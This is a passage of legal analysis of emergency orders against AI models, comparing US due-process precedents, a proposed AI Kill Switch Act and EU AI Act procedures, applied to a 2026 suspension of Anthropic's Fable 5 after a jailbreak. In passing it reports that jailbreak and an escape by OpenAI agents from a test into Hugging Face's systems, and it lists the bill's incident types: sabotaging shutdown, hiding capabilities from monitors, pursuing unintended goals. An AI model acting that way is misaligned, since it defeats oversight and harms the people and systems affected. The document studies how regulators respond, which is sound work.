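A developer would first have to show that an emergency order took something that counts as property. Barchi had a licence that the state could suspend only for particular reasons. Anthropic needed no licence to release Fable 5, so it would have had to rely on its ownership of the model, its contracts or its existing business. Such a claim might well succeed against an ordinary safety order, but it would be harder to win against an export restriction, since courts have traditionally deferred heavily to the government on foreign trade and national security.

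If the developer gets that far, the judge has to weigh the public interest in the halt, and the three factors offer little help when the harm is enormous but unlikely. Suppose leaving a model online during a hearing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is only $1 million. A halt that costs $20 million over the same period is clearly worthwhile on the first estimate but wasteful on the second. A report on a single jailbreak is unlikely to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

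Courts will probably defer to the government on this when it acts quickly, as they did in the poultry case. Under *Barry*, though, once the model is offline, the government would need a reason other than the danger itself to delay the hearing, such as needing time to finish its tests. A developer that wants a reliable result may also want some of that time.

The private interest is hard to measure because models go out of date quickly. If a model leads its market for six months, the 90 days allowed to the FDIC would take up half of that period. In *Barchi v. Sarafan* (1977), the trial court in the racing case found that a suspended trainer could lose the horses in his stable, often permanently, and that winning a later review would not bring back the missed races. A developer whose customers rebuild their products around a rival's model is in much the same position, and unlike Eldridge, it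 would receive no back payment if it won. The government could reply that a large developer usually has other products to sell, as Anthropic did, and can survive a delay that would ruin a horse trainer.

Under *Mathews*, judges assess the risk of error by looking at how a procedure performs in most cases rather than in rare exceptions, but there have been too few emergency orders against AI models to do this. The officials in the older cases also relied on facts that are fairly easy to check, such as a laboratory result or a refusal that two police officers witnessed, whereas an order against a model usually depends on a prediction about what its users will do.

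More procedure would help answer some of these questions. Government testers could quickly check Anthropic's claim that cheaper models found the same vulnerabilities, and both sides could argue about the results in writing. A hearing would be less useful for deciding how much extra hacking ability is too much for the public to have, because that is mainly a policy judgment, and the developer is no better placed to make it than the government.

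The three factors work worst for a model's users. Each user may lose only a little, but their combined losses could exceed the developer's. Judges normally look at the interest of the person who brings the case, and many users would have no right to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing when the government withdrew their home's certification, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A company like Legion LegalTech would have to explain why losing access to Fable 5 was different. Separate hearings for thousands of customers would also be impractical, but an agency could invite them to describe their losses in writing before it decides whether to keep an order.

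The June order lasted 18 days, and the precedents support both sides on whether a delay that long is lawful. Barchi's suspension was shorter and still unlawful, but on the timetable in *Mallen*, the FDIC would not yet have had to hold the hearing. Anthropic probably had the better argument, because the order set no date for a hearing and no separate body had found grounds for it. But the order might easily have ended before a court could rule on the delay.

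### Urgency under the EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights starts from a clearer rule. Article 41 gives every person the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. It also gives them access to their file and requires the administration to explain its decisions. These rights would protect a developer if the European Commission restricted its general-purpose model. Article 41 does not bind national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, but when they act under EU law, the EU's Court of Justice holds them to much the same right as a general principle. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal and a hearing within a reasonable time.

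The Court of Justice lets authorities postpone the hearing when they have an urgent reason. *Dokter* (2006) concerned Dutch measures against foot-and-mouth disease. The court accepted that officials could act before farmers had checked and answered the evidence, provided the farmers could contest the measures effectively afterward. In *Kadi* (2008), which concerned freezing the assets of people suspected of financing terrorism, the court recognised that advance warning would let a suspect move the money. Even so, the authorities had to give their reasons when they froze the assets or as soon as possible afterward.

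A halt to an AI system is usually closer to the farm case, since officials need speed to prevent harm more than they need surprise. But a later ruling on asset freezes may be more useful to developers. In *France v. People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2011), the Court of Justice held that the need for surprise justified acting without a prior hearing only for the first freeze. Before deciding to keep an organisation on the list, the EU had to disclose the evidence against it and let it respond. The same approach would allow an urgent order against a model but require a hearing before any renewal. It would give little help to a developer under an open-ended order like the one against Anthropic, which never came up for renewal.

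The EU's AI Act applies Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, a product-safety law, to national measures against risky AI systems. Under that article, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterward and promptly review the measure.

### No fixed deadline and no automatic start

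Neither the US Constitution nor the Charter sets a number of days for a post-action hearing. Courts ask whether the hearing was prompt or came within a reasonable time, and they usually decide after the delay has happened. Fixed limits have to come from legislation, although a constitutional ruling can push lawmakers to write them. Under its original 1966 power, the FDIC could suspend an indicted banker without any hearing. According to *Mallen*, a federal court found this unconstitutional in 1976, and two years later Congress added the 30-day and 60-day limits.

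The US cases do not require automatic review either. The poultry's owner had to sue, Montrym had to ask at the registry office, and the banker had to write to the FDIC within 30 days of receiving his order. The EU rule on urgent product measures comes closer, since its wording requires the authority to review the measure whether or not the company complains. But the reviewer is the same authority that issued the measure, and the requirement to review it "promptly" is no more exact than the American standard.

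If an authority ignores these duties, the affected party normally has to go to court to enforce them. Barchi won his case in the Supreme Court in 1979, three years after officials imposed a 15-day suspension.

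## Deadlines, expiry and renewal

Fixed deadlines have to come from legislation, and the closest the United States has to a timetable for AI is a bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its deadlines are nearly the same as those in US aviation law, but they would help a company much less if the government had shut it down by mistake. The bill also has no expiry clause, so an order could last indefinitely even if officials met every deadline.

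### The review clause of the AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to congressional records. It had one cosponsor, Representative Moran, and went to the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection. Perez finished the current version of his study on 4 October and reports no later action on the bill. Lieu's office published a draft from 13 July with the same review periods that Perez gives for the introduced bill.

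Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, a term that includes deadly malfunctions and loss of human control. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require the company to stop a model's output, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down, as long as the measure was proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the determination, but would not have to give the company any reasons.

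Review would then take three steps:

1. The company has 48 hours after the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider it. The order stays in force in the meantime.
2. The Secretary has five days after the petition to decide. If the Secretary does nothing, the bill treats the petition as refused.
3. The company has 60 days after the order to ask a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

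The bill gives a company 60 days to file for review in the D.C. Circuit but sets no deadline for the judges to decide. Perez summarises this step as D.C. Circuit review within 60 days, which could be misread as a limit on the court. The 60 days run from the order, not from the Secretary's answer, so a company that waits the full seven days for an answer has 53 left. The clause does not require it to wait, so it could probably go to court on the first day, although the judges might decline to hear the case while a petition to the Secretary was still pending.

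The rule on silence helps the company in one way. The department has finished with the petition by the seventh day, so its lawyers can't tell a court to wait while officials consider it. But the Secretary could also dispose of an awkward petition by ignoring it, and the court would then have no written answer to examine.

Under the bill, the Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an emergency order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary could order a shutdown without a hearing, though it might cost a large developer far more than the fine. A company that believed an order was unlawful and kept its system running for 60 days could owe $1.2 billion, so almost any company would comply before challenging the order.

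Only the company that receives the order can use the clause. The company must, as far as practicable, tell its users about the order and how it might affect them. A hospital or bank that depends on the system would get this notice but could not file its own petition.

After a refusal, the bill provides for no further review of the order by officials, periodic or otherwise, and sets no conditions for restoring the system. The D.C. Circuit would presumably ask whether the order was lawful when the Secretary made it, which would not help a company that had since repaired the fault.

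### Timetables already in force

The table compares the bill with five procedures already in use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares. Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can halt a source of dangerous pollution. Under Federal Rule 65(b), a judge can issue a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side, to prevent harm until both can appear.

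| Order | How review starts | Deadlines | When the order lapses | Automatic or on petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Company petitions within 48 hours of the order | Answer within 5 days of the petition; court filing within 60 days of the order | No date | Petition only |
| Aviation certificate order, 49 U.S.C. 44709(e) | Recipient petitions within 48 hours of receiving the order | Ruling on the emergency within 5 days of the petition; final decision within 60 days of the appeal | No date | Petition only |
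| Food facility suspension, 21 U.S.C. 350d(b) | Agency must offer a hearing | Hearing within 2 business days of the order; review of a repair plan within 14 days of its submission | No date | Automatic offer of a hearing |
| Securities trading suspension | Affected person petitions the SEC | None for the SEC's answer | After 10 business days at most | Review on petition; automatic expiry |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | EPA sues if it wants to keep the order | Suit within 60 days of the order | After 60 days; a suit adds 14 days, or more if the court agrees | Automatic expiry |
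| Temporary restraining order, Rule 65(b) | Court schedules a hearing; the restrained party may also move to end the order | Hearing at the earliest possible time; motion on 2 days' notice | After 14 days at most, unless the court extends it | Automatic hearing and expiry; motion also possible |

The bill's three numbers may well come from aviation law, which uses them differently. Under the U.S. Code, an appeal normally suspends an FAA order against a certificate, such as a pilot's licence. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect at once. But if the recipient petitions the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, and it finds no emergency, the order is suspended until the appeal ends. The NTSB must also decide the whole appeal within 60 days, whereas the bill's 60-day limit binds only the company. This procedure covers certificates, and the FAA grounded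 the 737 MAX under a different power.

Congress added the five-day ruling in April 2000. Before then, no administrative body could review the FAA's claim that an emergency existed, according to the NTSB's *Practice and procedures*.

Under the NTSB rule, a judge assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true and asks whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise safety. The judge has some room to look further, but a pilot who thinks the allegations are wrong will usually have to wait for the full hearing to dispute them. That hearing includes documents, oral evidence and cross-examination, and typically lasts one or two days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

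This rule would help an AI developer with only some arguments. Anthropic could have argued within the five days that the Fable 5 jailbreak, even as officials described it, was not an emergency. It would probably have had to wait for the appeal to dispute what the jailbreak actually let people do.

Food law provides the fastest hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the government can suspend a food plant's registration when its food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. A suspended plant may not sell food in the United States. The agency must offer an informal hearing within two business days of the order, unless the company agrees to another date. The hearing covers whether the suspension should continue and what the company must do to end it. The Code also requires a similar offer within two days for mandatory food recalls.

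The later stages are less strict. If the suspension continues, the company must submit a plan for correcting the problem. The agency has 14 days to review the plan but can set itself a different period. The health secretary may delegate the power to suspend or reinstate a plant only to the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration. This probably discourages careless suspensions, but every reopening also has to wait for a very senior official. The suspension has no end date, so a company that loses the hearing has no guarantee of another.

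Under the Clean Air Act, an EPA emergency order lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues the polluter. In May 2021 the EPA used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had showered nearby homes with oil droplets. The government filed suit in July, just before the 60 days ran out. This rule means a company doesn't have to start the court case itself, and it knows by a fixed date whether the government is prepared to defend the order in court.

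A temporary restraining order gives the restrained party the most protection of the six. A judge must review sworn evidence before the order takes effect, and can extend it beyond 14 days only for a good reason, and only for a similar period unless the restrained party agrees to a longer one. The court must also hold a hearing as soon as possible. If the party that obtained the order does not pursue its case at the hearing, the judge must cancel the order. In an AI case, a judge would have to understand the evidence within days, which is much harder when it consists of classified intelligence or disputed model tests than when the case concerns, for example, a threatened demolition.

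These procedures also differ in what happens when an official misses a deadline. Under the AI bill, the order stays in force. Under *49 USC 20104*, if a railway petitions for review of an emergency rail safety order and the review takes longer than 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary of Transportation decides in writing that the emergency still exists. A small amendment would add the same rule to the AI bill, and it would create very little extra work for an official who believed the danger continued.

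### Serial renewal

An expiry date is of little use if the authority can replace each order with another. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978).

In 1975, the SEC could suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a hearing. That April it suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a mining company, and then issued one ten-day order after another, about 37 in all, until trading resumed in May 1976. An earlier series of orders against the company had lasted from November 1973 to January 1975. Samuel Sloan, a trader who owned 13 of the company's shares and had also bet on the price falling, challenged the practice and argued the case himself.

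The SEC argued that it decided afresh every ten days whether the public interest still required a suspension. All the justices ruled against it. The Court held that the SEC could not extend a suspension past the first ten days because of a single set of circumstances, however often it repeated its decision. It called even one suspension without notice or a hearing an "awesome power" and refused to expand that power without clear authority from Congress.

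The SEC also objected that some dangers last longer than ten days. The Court replied that Congress had provided other ways to deal with them. The SEC could suspend a security's registration for up to a year, or revoke it, after notice and a hearing. It could also ask a court for an injunction. The short suspension was meant to cover the time before one of these slower procedures could begin.

The suspension had ended by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The justices decided the case anyway, because the SEC might issue another suspension and each order expired too soon for a court to review it. Unless courts do the same for emergency orders against AI, a short expiry period adopted to protect the developer could keep them from ever ruling on whether an order was lawful.

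*Sloan* rests on the wording of one statute, not on the Constitution, so Congress can allow renewals. For example, the U.S. Code lets the federal rail regulator take emergency control of rail traffic for up to 30 days and extend it by up to 240 more while the emergency continues. The ruling also doesn't help against an order that has no expiry date. The Commerce Department never had to renew its June letter to Anthropic, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would never have to renew an order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

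An authority may also replace an order after losing in court, as the Interior Department did with its 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling. The judge who had blocked the first moratorium held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in fees. But as Perez recounts, an appeals court reversed the contempt ruling because the injunction had named only the first moratorium. A law that limits renewals would therefore have to cover any new order with the same effect and factual basis.

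### Perez's proposal

Perez proposes a new emergency power with limits built into each order. The responsible agency could act where this is necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. It could direct orders at the firms that host models, supply computing power or carry an AI agent's requests to other software. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. It would also have to:

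- state its reasons;
- expire after a short period set by statute, unless the authority renews it on a fresh showing of necessity;
- specify the conditions for resuming operation, and who may certify that the company has met them.

Perez's proposal would give affected parties access to prompt review. The review clause in the AI Kill Switch Act is narrower and covers only the company under the order. Perez contrasts his proposal with one by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which the suspension of a registration has no time limit.

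The requirement to state reasons is the least controversial part, and a short petition deadline makes it more important. A company with 48 hours to contest an order can't prepare much of a challenge if it has to spend that time working out what the government is worried about.

Perez does not say how short the period should be. In existing statutes it ranges from ten business days to 60 days. It should be long enough for the authority to complete some tests. Otherwise, officials will have only the first day's evidence when they decide whether to renew. In June 2026, the repair, the testing and the return took less than three weeks in total. This suggests that an initial period of two to four weeks could be realistic, but it is only one case, and both sides were under unusual pressure to finish.

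A "fresh showing of necessity" might require new facts, as in *Sloan*, or it might require the authority to prove again that the danger exists, using the original evidence and whatever it has learned since. The first reading would sometimes force the authority to release a dangerous AI model because nothing about it had changed. Perez probably means the second, since he writes of necessity and not of new circumstances. But the second reading may change little if the agency that issued the order judges its own showing, since the SEC in *Sloan* also claimed to have reconsidered the need for its order every ten days. Perez does not specify who would judge the showing, and he sets no limit on the number of renewals.

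Rail law already provides for named conditions for resumption. An emergency safety order must describe the dangerous condition and set out standards and procedures for obtaining relief. After the Lac-Mégantic disaster, the US rail regulator issued an order on 2 August 2013 with six requirements for securing unattended trains. It had granted two railway associations partial relief by 27 August, before the order took effect.

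Such conditions are harder to write for an AI model. Railway engineers know how to hold a parked train in place, but on the day of an emergency order nobody may know what would make a model safe enough. Officials reportedly wanted Fable 5 to have safeguards that nobody could bypass, and a condition like that could have kept it offline permanently. The first order could instead name only the tests that the authority will run, and a renewal would then have to state the result the model must achieve.

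Perez notes that the June suspension followed his preferred course of withdrawal, tested repair and staged return, although no law required it. This is a fair description of the return, but the order lacked reasons, an end date and conditions. The case therefore also shows how little of his proposal a government will adopt voluntarily.

### When the danger outlasts the deadline

A model that could help attackers when it was restricted will still be able to when the restriction expires, unless somebody has repaired it. An expiry clause therefore adds a risk of restoring a dangerous system by mistake. A rough calculation shows when that risk is worth taking.

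Suppose an order against a model has reached a possible expiry date, and consider the following month. Define:

- *p*: the probability that the model is still dangerous;
- *H*: the harm it would do if it returned while still dangerous;
- *C*: the cost of keeping a safe model offline for the month, including the cost to its users;
- *s*: the probability that an order with no expiry date stays in force if the model is safe;
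- *r*: the probability that the authority renews an expiring order if the model is safe;
- *q*: the probability that the authority fails to renew an expiring order if the model is dangerous.

The expected costs of mistakes are then:

- Order with no expiry date: (1 − *p*) × *s* × *C*
- Order that expires unless renewed: *p* × *q* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *C*

This assumes that the authority never lifts an open-ended order too early, which favors such orders. It also leaves out the cost of the renewal procedure.

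The numbers in this example are illustrative. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is still dangerous, in which case putting it back online would cause $1 billion in harm. Keeping a safe model offline costs $100 million. Without an expiry date, officials leave an order against a safe model in force 80 percent of the time. If the order expires unless renewed, they renew it only 30 percent of the time. They also fail to renew 5 percent of orders against dangerous models.

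The open-ended order then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $64 million. The expiring order costs 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $10 million, in harm from dangerous models, plus 0.8 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $24 million, from safe models that stay offline. The total is $34 million, so the expiry clause is better.

| Change to the illustrative numbers | No expiry date | Expires unless renewed |
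|---|---|---|
| None | $64 million | $34 million |
| Harm is $10 billion | $64 million | $124 million |
| Officials renew orders against safe models 80 percent of the time | $64 million | $74 million |
| The law forbids any renewal | $64 million | $200 million |

With the other numbers unchanged, the expiry clause becomes the worse choice once the possible harm exceeds $4 billion. If officials let only 1 percent of the orders against dangerous models lapse, that threshold would rise to $20 billion. So the objection to expiry depends on how reliably the authority renews the orders it should, as well as on how serious the danger is. A legislature can make renewal more reliable. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the EPA can keep its order in effect by filing suit in time, without having to win the case.

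An expiry clause is worth having only if it makes officials renew fewer orders against safe systems. If they renew every order on the same documents, as in the third row of the table, the clause frees no safe systems, and an order could still lapse by accident. This is the best argument for a demanding version of Perez's fresh showing.

The last row shows what the rule in *Sloan* would do on its own. A ban on renewal works for share trading because the SEC can use a slower procedure with a hearing. A ban on renewing emergency orders against AI systems would need a similar procedure.

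If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of an accidental lapse outweighs any benefit of automatic expiry. But a lapse doesn't have to restore the whole system. The AI Kill Switch Act lists several measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. A statute could replace an expired shutdown with one of these and require a separate decision to restore the rest. That would reduce the harm when a shutdown lapses by accident or lasts too long, at least when engineers can separate the dangerous capability from the others.

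### June 2026 on the bill's timetable

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, and the Act probably would not have applied to them anyway.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Anthropic almost certainly meets this revenue test if "such technology" means its large models in general. If the phrase means only the particular model, the bill could not cover any new model. Fable 5, for example, had been on sale for three days and had earned nothing in 2025. The drafters presumably intended the first reading, and the department could update the definitions by rule.

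A larger obstacle is the definition of a covered incident. It includes four kinds of event, all outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
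- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The jailbreak fits none of these well. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 for help with software vulnerabilities, and the model gave it. Nobody has reported deaths or damage as a result. The government's best argument would have been that Fable 5 acted against Anthropic's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. But that example requires the model to pursue an unintended goal, and Anthropic could have replied that the researchers were testing it. The suspected access by a China-linked group fits even less well, because it concerned who was using Mythos, not how the model behaved.

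In a statement that Rep. Lieu's office published with the bill, a supporter says it is meant for systems that malfunction, cause serious harm or slip out of human control. The June order was about people misusing a system that worked. Perez adds that the bill applies only after an incident, whereas the Commerce Department was trying to prevent one. With the bill in force, officials would probably still have needed export controls.

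The bill would be easier to apply to what happened the following month, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This looks like a loss-of-control scenario, but OpenAI could have cited the exception for structured testing. The department would then have had to argue that the test ended when the agents got out. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which supports that argument but doesn't settle it.

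Suppose the bill had been law and had covered Anthropic's case, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had issued an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. Anthropic would have had until 5:21 pm on Sunday to petition. If it had used all that time, the Secretary's answer would have been due on Friday 19 June, a federal holiday. Anthropic could have filed in the D.C. Circuit until 11 August, six weeks after the actual controls ended.

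The other procedures would have produced these dates:

| Timetable | First hearing or decision due | When the order would have lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 19 June | No date |
| Aviation certificates | 19 June | No date; final decision by 13 August if Anthropic had appealed on 14 June |
| Food facilities | 16 June | No date |
| Securities trading | No date | 29 June |
| Clean Air Act | No date | 11 August, unless the government sued |
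| Temporary restraining order | Earliest possible time | 26 June, unless the court extended it |

The bill would have required an answer 11 days before the controls ended on 30 June, but a refusal or silence would have met that requirement. Anthropic would then have been back in the same negotiation with a clear route to court, though it never used the routes to court it had in June.

The food statute's timetable might have helped more. It would have required a hearing by Tuesday 16 June, by which time talks between Anthropic and the government had reportedly stalled. A hearing under that statute must cover what the company has to do to get its registration back, and Anthropic had no such conditions in writing.

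A restraining order would have reached its 14-day limit on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. To keep Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, offline after that, the government would have had to persuade a judge that it was still too dangerous for the public.

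## Automatic referral to a second authority in the EU

A national authority that restricts an AI system under the EU AI Act normally has to report the measure to the European Commission and every other member state. An objection from any of them can lead to a binding decision that the measure was wrong, even if the developer has not sued or complained. If none of them objects, the measure stands, even if nobody outside the country that imposed it has examined it.

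### A national measure from start to finish

Suppose that in 2028 the Austrian authority that supervises AI products suspects that a program for ranking job applicants discriminates against women. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act.

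If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct the fault, withdraw the system from the market or recall it. The operator is usually the developer, but the term also covers importers, distributors and deployers. The authority sets the deadline for correction, which cannot exceed 15 working days. In an urgent case, it could presumably allow only one day.

If the operator does not correct the fault in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on the Austrian market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures provisional. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of them without undue delay, describing the alleged breach, the risk, the duration of the measure and the operator's arguments. It must also indicate which of four grounds apply, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*:

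- a practice that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring;
- a high-risk system's failure to meet the Act's requirements;
- a defect in the official technical standards that developers may rely on to show compliance;
- a breach of the transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content.

The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified under the Act.

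An objection starts the Act's Union safeguard procedure. *Article 81* requires the European Commission to consult the Austrian authority and the operator, evaluate the measure and decide whether it is justified. The Commission has six months, or 60 days for a banned practice. Both periods run from the original notification, so an objection on the last day of the three-month objection period leaves the Commission three months to decide. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, Austria must withdraw the measure.

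| Step | Ordinary limit | Limit for a banned practice | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's chance to comment before a measure | At least 10 working days, unless urgency makes this impossible | Same | The authority may act |
| Correction by the operator | At most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law says so | Same | The authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system |
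| Notification of a provisional measure | Without undue delay | Same | No stated consequence |
| Objections | 3 months from receipt of the notification | 30 days | The measure counts as justified |
| Commission decision | 6 months from the notification | 60 days | No stated consequence |
| Withdrawal of an unjustified measure | No fixed limit | Same | No stated consequence |

### Confirmation by silence

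Under the three-month rule, a notified measure stays in force and becomes harder to remove if officials do nothing, whereas an expiry clause would end it. The rule therefore lowers the chance that a dangerous system returns to the market, but raises the chance that a safe one is kept off it.

A practical argument for this is that the Commission would need a large staff to examine every measure from 27 member states in detail. Most measures are probably uncontroversial, and the authorities that know the product can pick out the doubtful ones. The weakness is that authorities can stay silent for several reasons. One may have studied the Austrian evidence and agreed with it, while another may have nobody who understands hiring software.

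The procedure mainly protects the single market. If Austria bans a product that remains on sale in Germany, companies face different rules in each country, and a government could use safety as a pretext for keeping out foreign competitors. An objection requires the Commission to settle the matter for the whole EU. The operator benefits if the ban was a mistake, but it cannot file an objection that starts the Commission's review. The authority that acted against the operator writes the notification that presents the operator's arguments to the other countries. The Commission must consult the operator once a review begins, but under Article 81 it has to send its decision only to the national authorities.

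The operator can still seek an objection indirectly. Under Article 11(9) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities presume that a product is non-compliant once another member state has decided that it is. An authority can reject this presumption if its own investigation finds the opposite, and it must consider anything the operator submits. A developer could therefore give its evidence to an authority in another country and hope that it objects. That authority may well have a reason to listen if hospitals or employers in its country use the system, because a confirmed measure would require it to restrict the system too.

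The same presumption can spread a mistake quickly. Authorities elsewhere might act on the Austrian decision before the three months end, although under the Regulation the presumption does not affect the safeguard procedure. The AI Act also requires the operator to correct the fault in every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so a developer that cannot easily maintain a separate Austrian version may withdraw its product from all 27 countries.

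A developer that obeys the first order may never get the second authority's review. That order can already require it to withdraw the system, but the period for objections begins only when the authority notifies a provisional measure, which it takes after the operator has failed to act. If the developer withdraws the system as instructed, the authority has no need for a provisional measure. If the problem extends beyond its own territory, the authority must still tell the Commission and the other member states what it ordered, but doing so does not start the period for objections. A developer that thinks the order is wrong therefore has to disobey it, and risk a fine, before the Commission can become involved under Article 81.

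### Hearings postponed for urgency

Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation sets out the operator's procedural rights. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, notify the operator of it without delay, and explain what remedies national law offers and the time limits for using them. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which gave no factual basis for its restrictions, would not have met this standard.

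A non-urgent case could take five weeks to reach a provisional measure, counting the minimum of ten working days for comments and the maximum time for correction. The authority may skip the prior hearing only if an urgent need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the law makes a hearing impossible.

The prompt review that must follow an urgent measure is properly called automatic, because it takes place whether or not the operator accepts the later hearing. It still matters after three months without an objection, because Article 79 expressly preserves the operator's rights under Article 18.

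Article 18 sets no deadline for the hearing or the review, and no standard of proof. It does not expressly bar the official who issued the measure from reviewing it, or end the measure if the authority never carries out the review. But a decision to keep the measure is arguably a new decision under Article 18. If so, the authority would have to give its exact grounds again and tell the operator how to challenge them, which would stop it from relying on its original reasons after its own tests had disproved them.

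It is less clear whether a deployer can claim these rights. Article 18 protects the "economic operator concerned", and the AI Act counts deployers as operators. An employer should therefore qualify if the authority orders it to stop using the hiring program. It probably would not qualify if it lost access because the developer withdrew the program, since the authority took no measure against the employer.

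### Misclassified, compliant and unlabelled systems

Article 80 of the AI Act covers a system that its developer has classified as not high-risk. If the authority disagrees and the developer does not bring the system into compliance, the same procedure of notification and objection follows.

Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The authority can require the operator to remove the risk, and the member state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. Even if none of them objects, the Commission must then consult the operator, evaluate the national measure, decide whether it is justified and tell the operator what it decided.

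This is the only procedure in the Act that requires a second authority to examine every national measure, but Article 82 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. A developer that has followed the rules is certain to get a review but could wait longer for the result than one that has broken them, which may get a decision within six months, but only if somebody objects.

Article 83 concerns formal faults, such as a missing CE mark (the label that declares a product compliant with EU law) or a failure to register the system. If the fault continues, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn. The article does not require the authority to refer the measure to the Commission. That is reasonable for a missing label, because its absence is easy to check and the developer can correct it quickly.

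### General-purpose models

The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models itself, through its AI Office. These are large models that can perform many kinds of task and that other companies build on. National authorities do not supervise them, so the Commission does not have to refer its measures to a second authority.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global annual turnover.

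Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models commits to reducing a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from such models, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles the talks that ended the June suspension, but the result would be a formal decision with legal effect. Anthropic's promise to supply computing power for government testing would be hard to count as such a commitment. The dialogue is also optional, and a developer whose model is already offline would be bargaining from much the same weak position as in the June talks.

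The European Commission added a faster power in July 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens such proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition matters in a case like Fable 5 because a successful jailbreak does not by itself prove that the developer neglected a legal duty.

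The article sets no maximum duration for an interim measure, no date for reviewing it and no conditions for lifting it. The drafters could have followed EU competition law, which requires the Commission to fix a period for its interim measures but lets it renew them. A developer might also argue that the power is invalid. The Commission adopted these rules under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings, and an order that keeps a model off the market seems to go beyond those details.

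The developer's rights come mainly from Article 94, which extends Article 18 to general-purpose models with the necessary adaptations (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). The Commission would therefore have to give its exact grounds for an urgent measure, hear the developer as soon as possible afterward and promptly review its decision.

The more detailed rights in the implementing rules apply only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings in a fining case. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, normally in no more than 50 pages, and can see the Commission's file. A developer under an interim measure might therefore have to attend its first hearing without having seen the file, unless it can rely directly on its right of access under the EU Charter.

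If a company that builds products on the model complained about it and the complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must let that company comment before deciding to close the case without a fine. The rules give no similar right to a company that depends on the model and wants it restored.

### What applies now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Articles 79 and 81 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed many of the rules that authorities would enforce under those articles.

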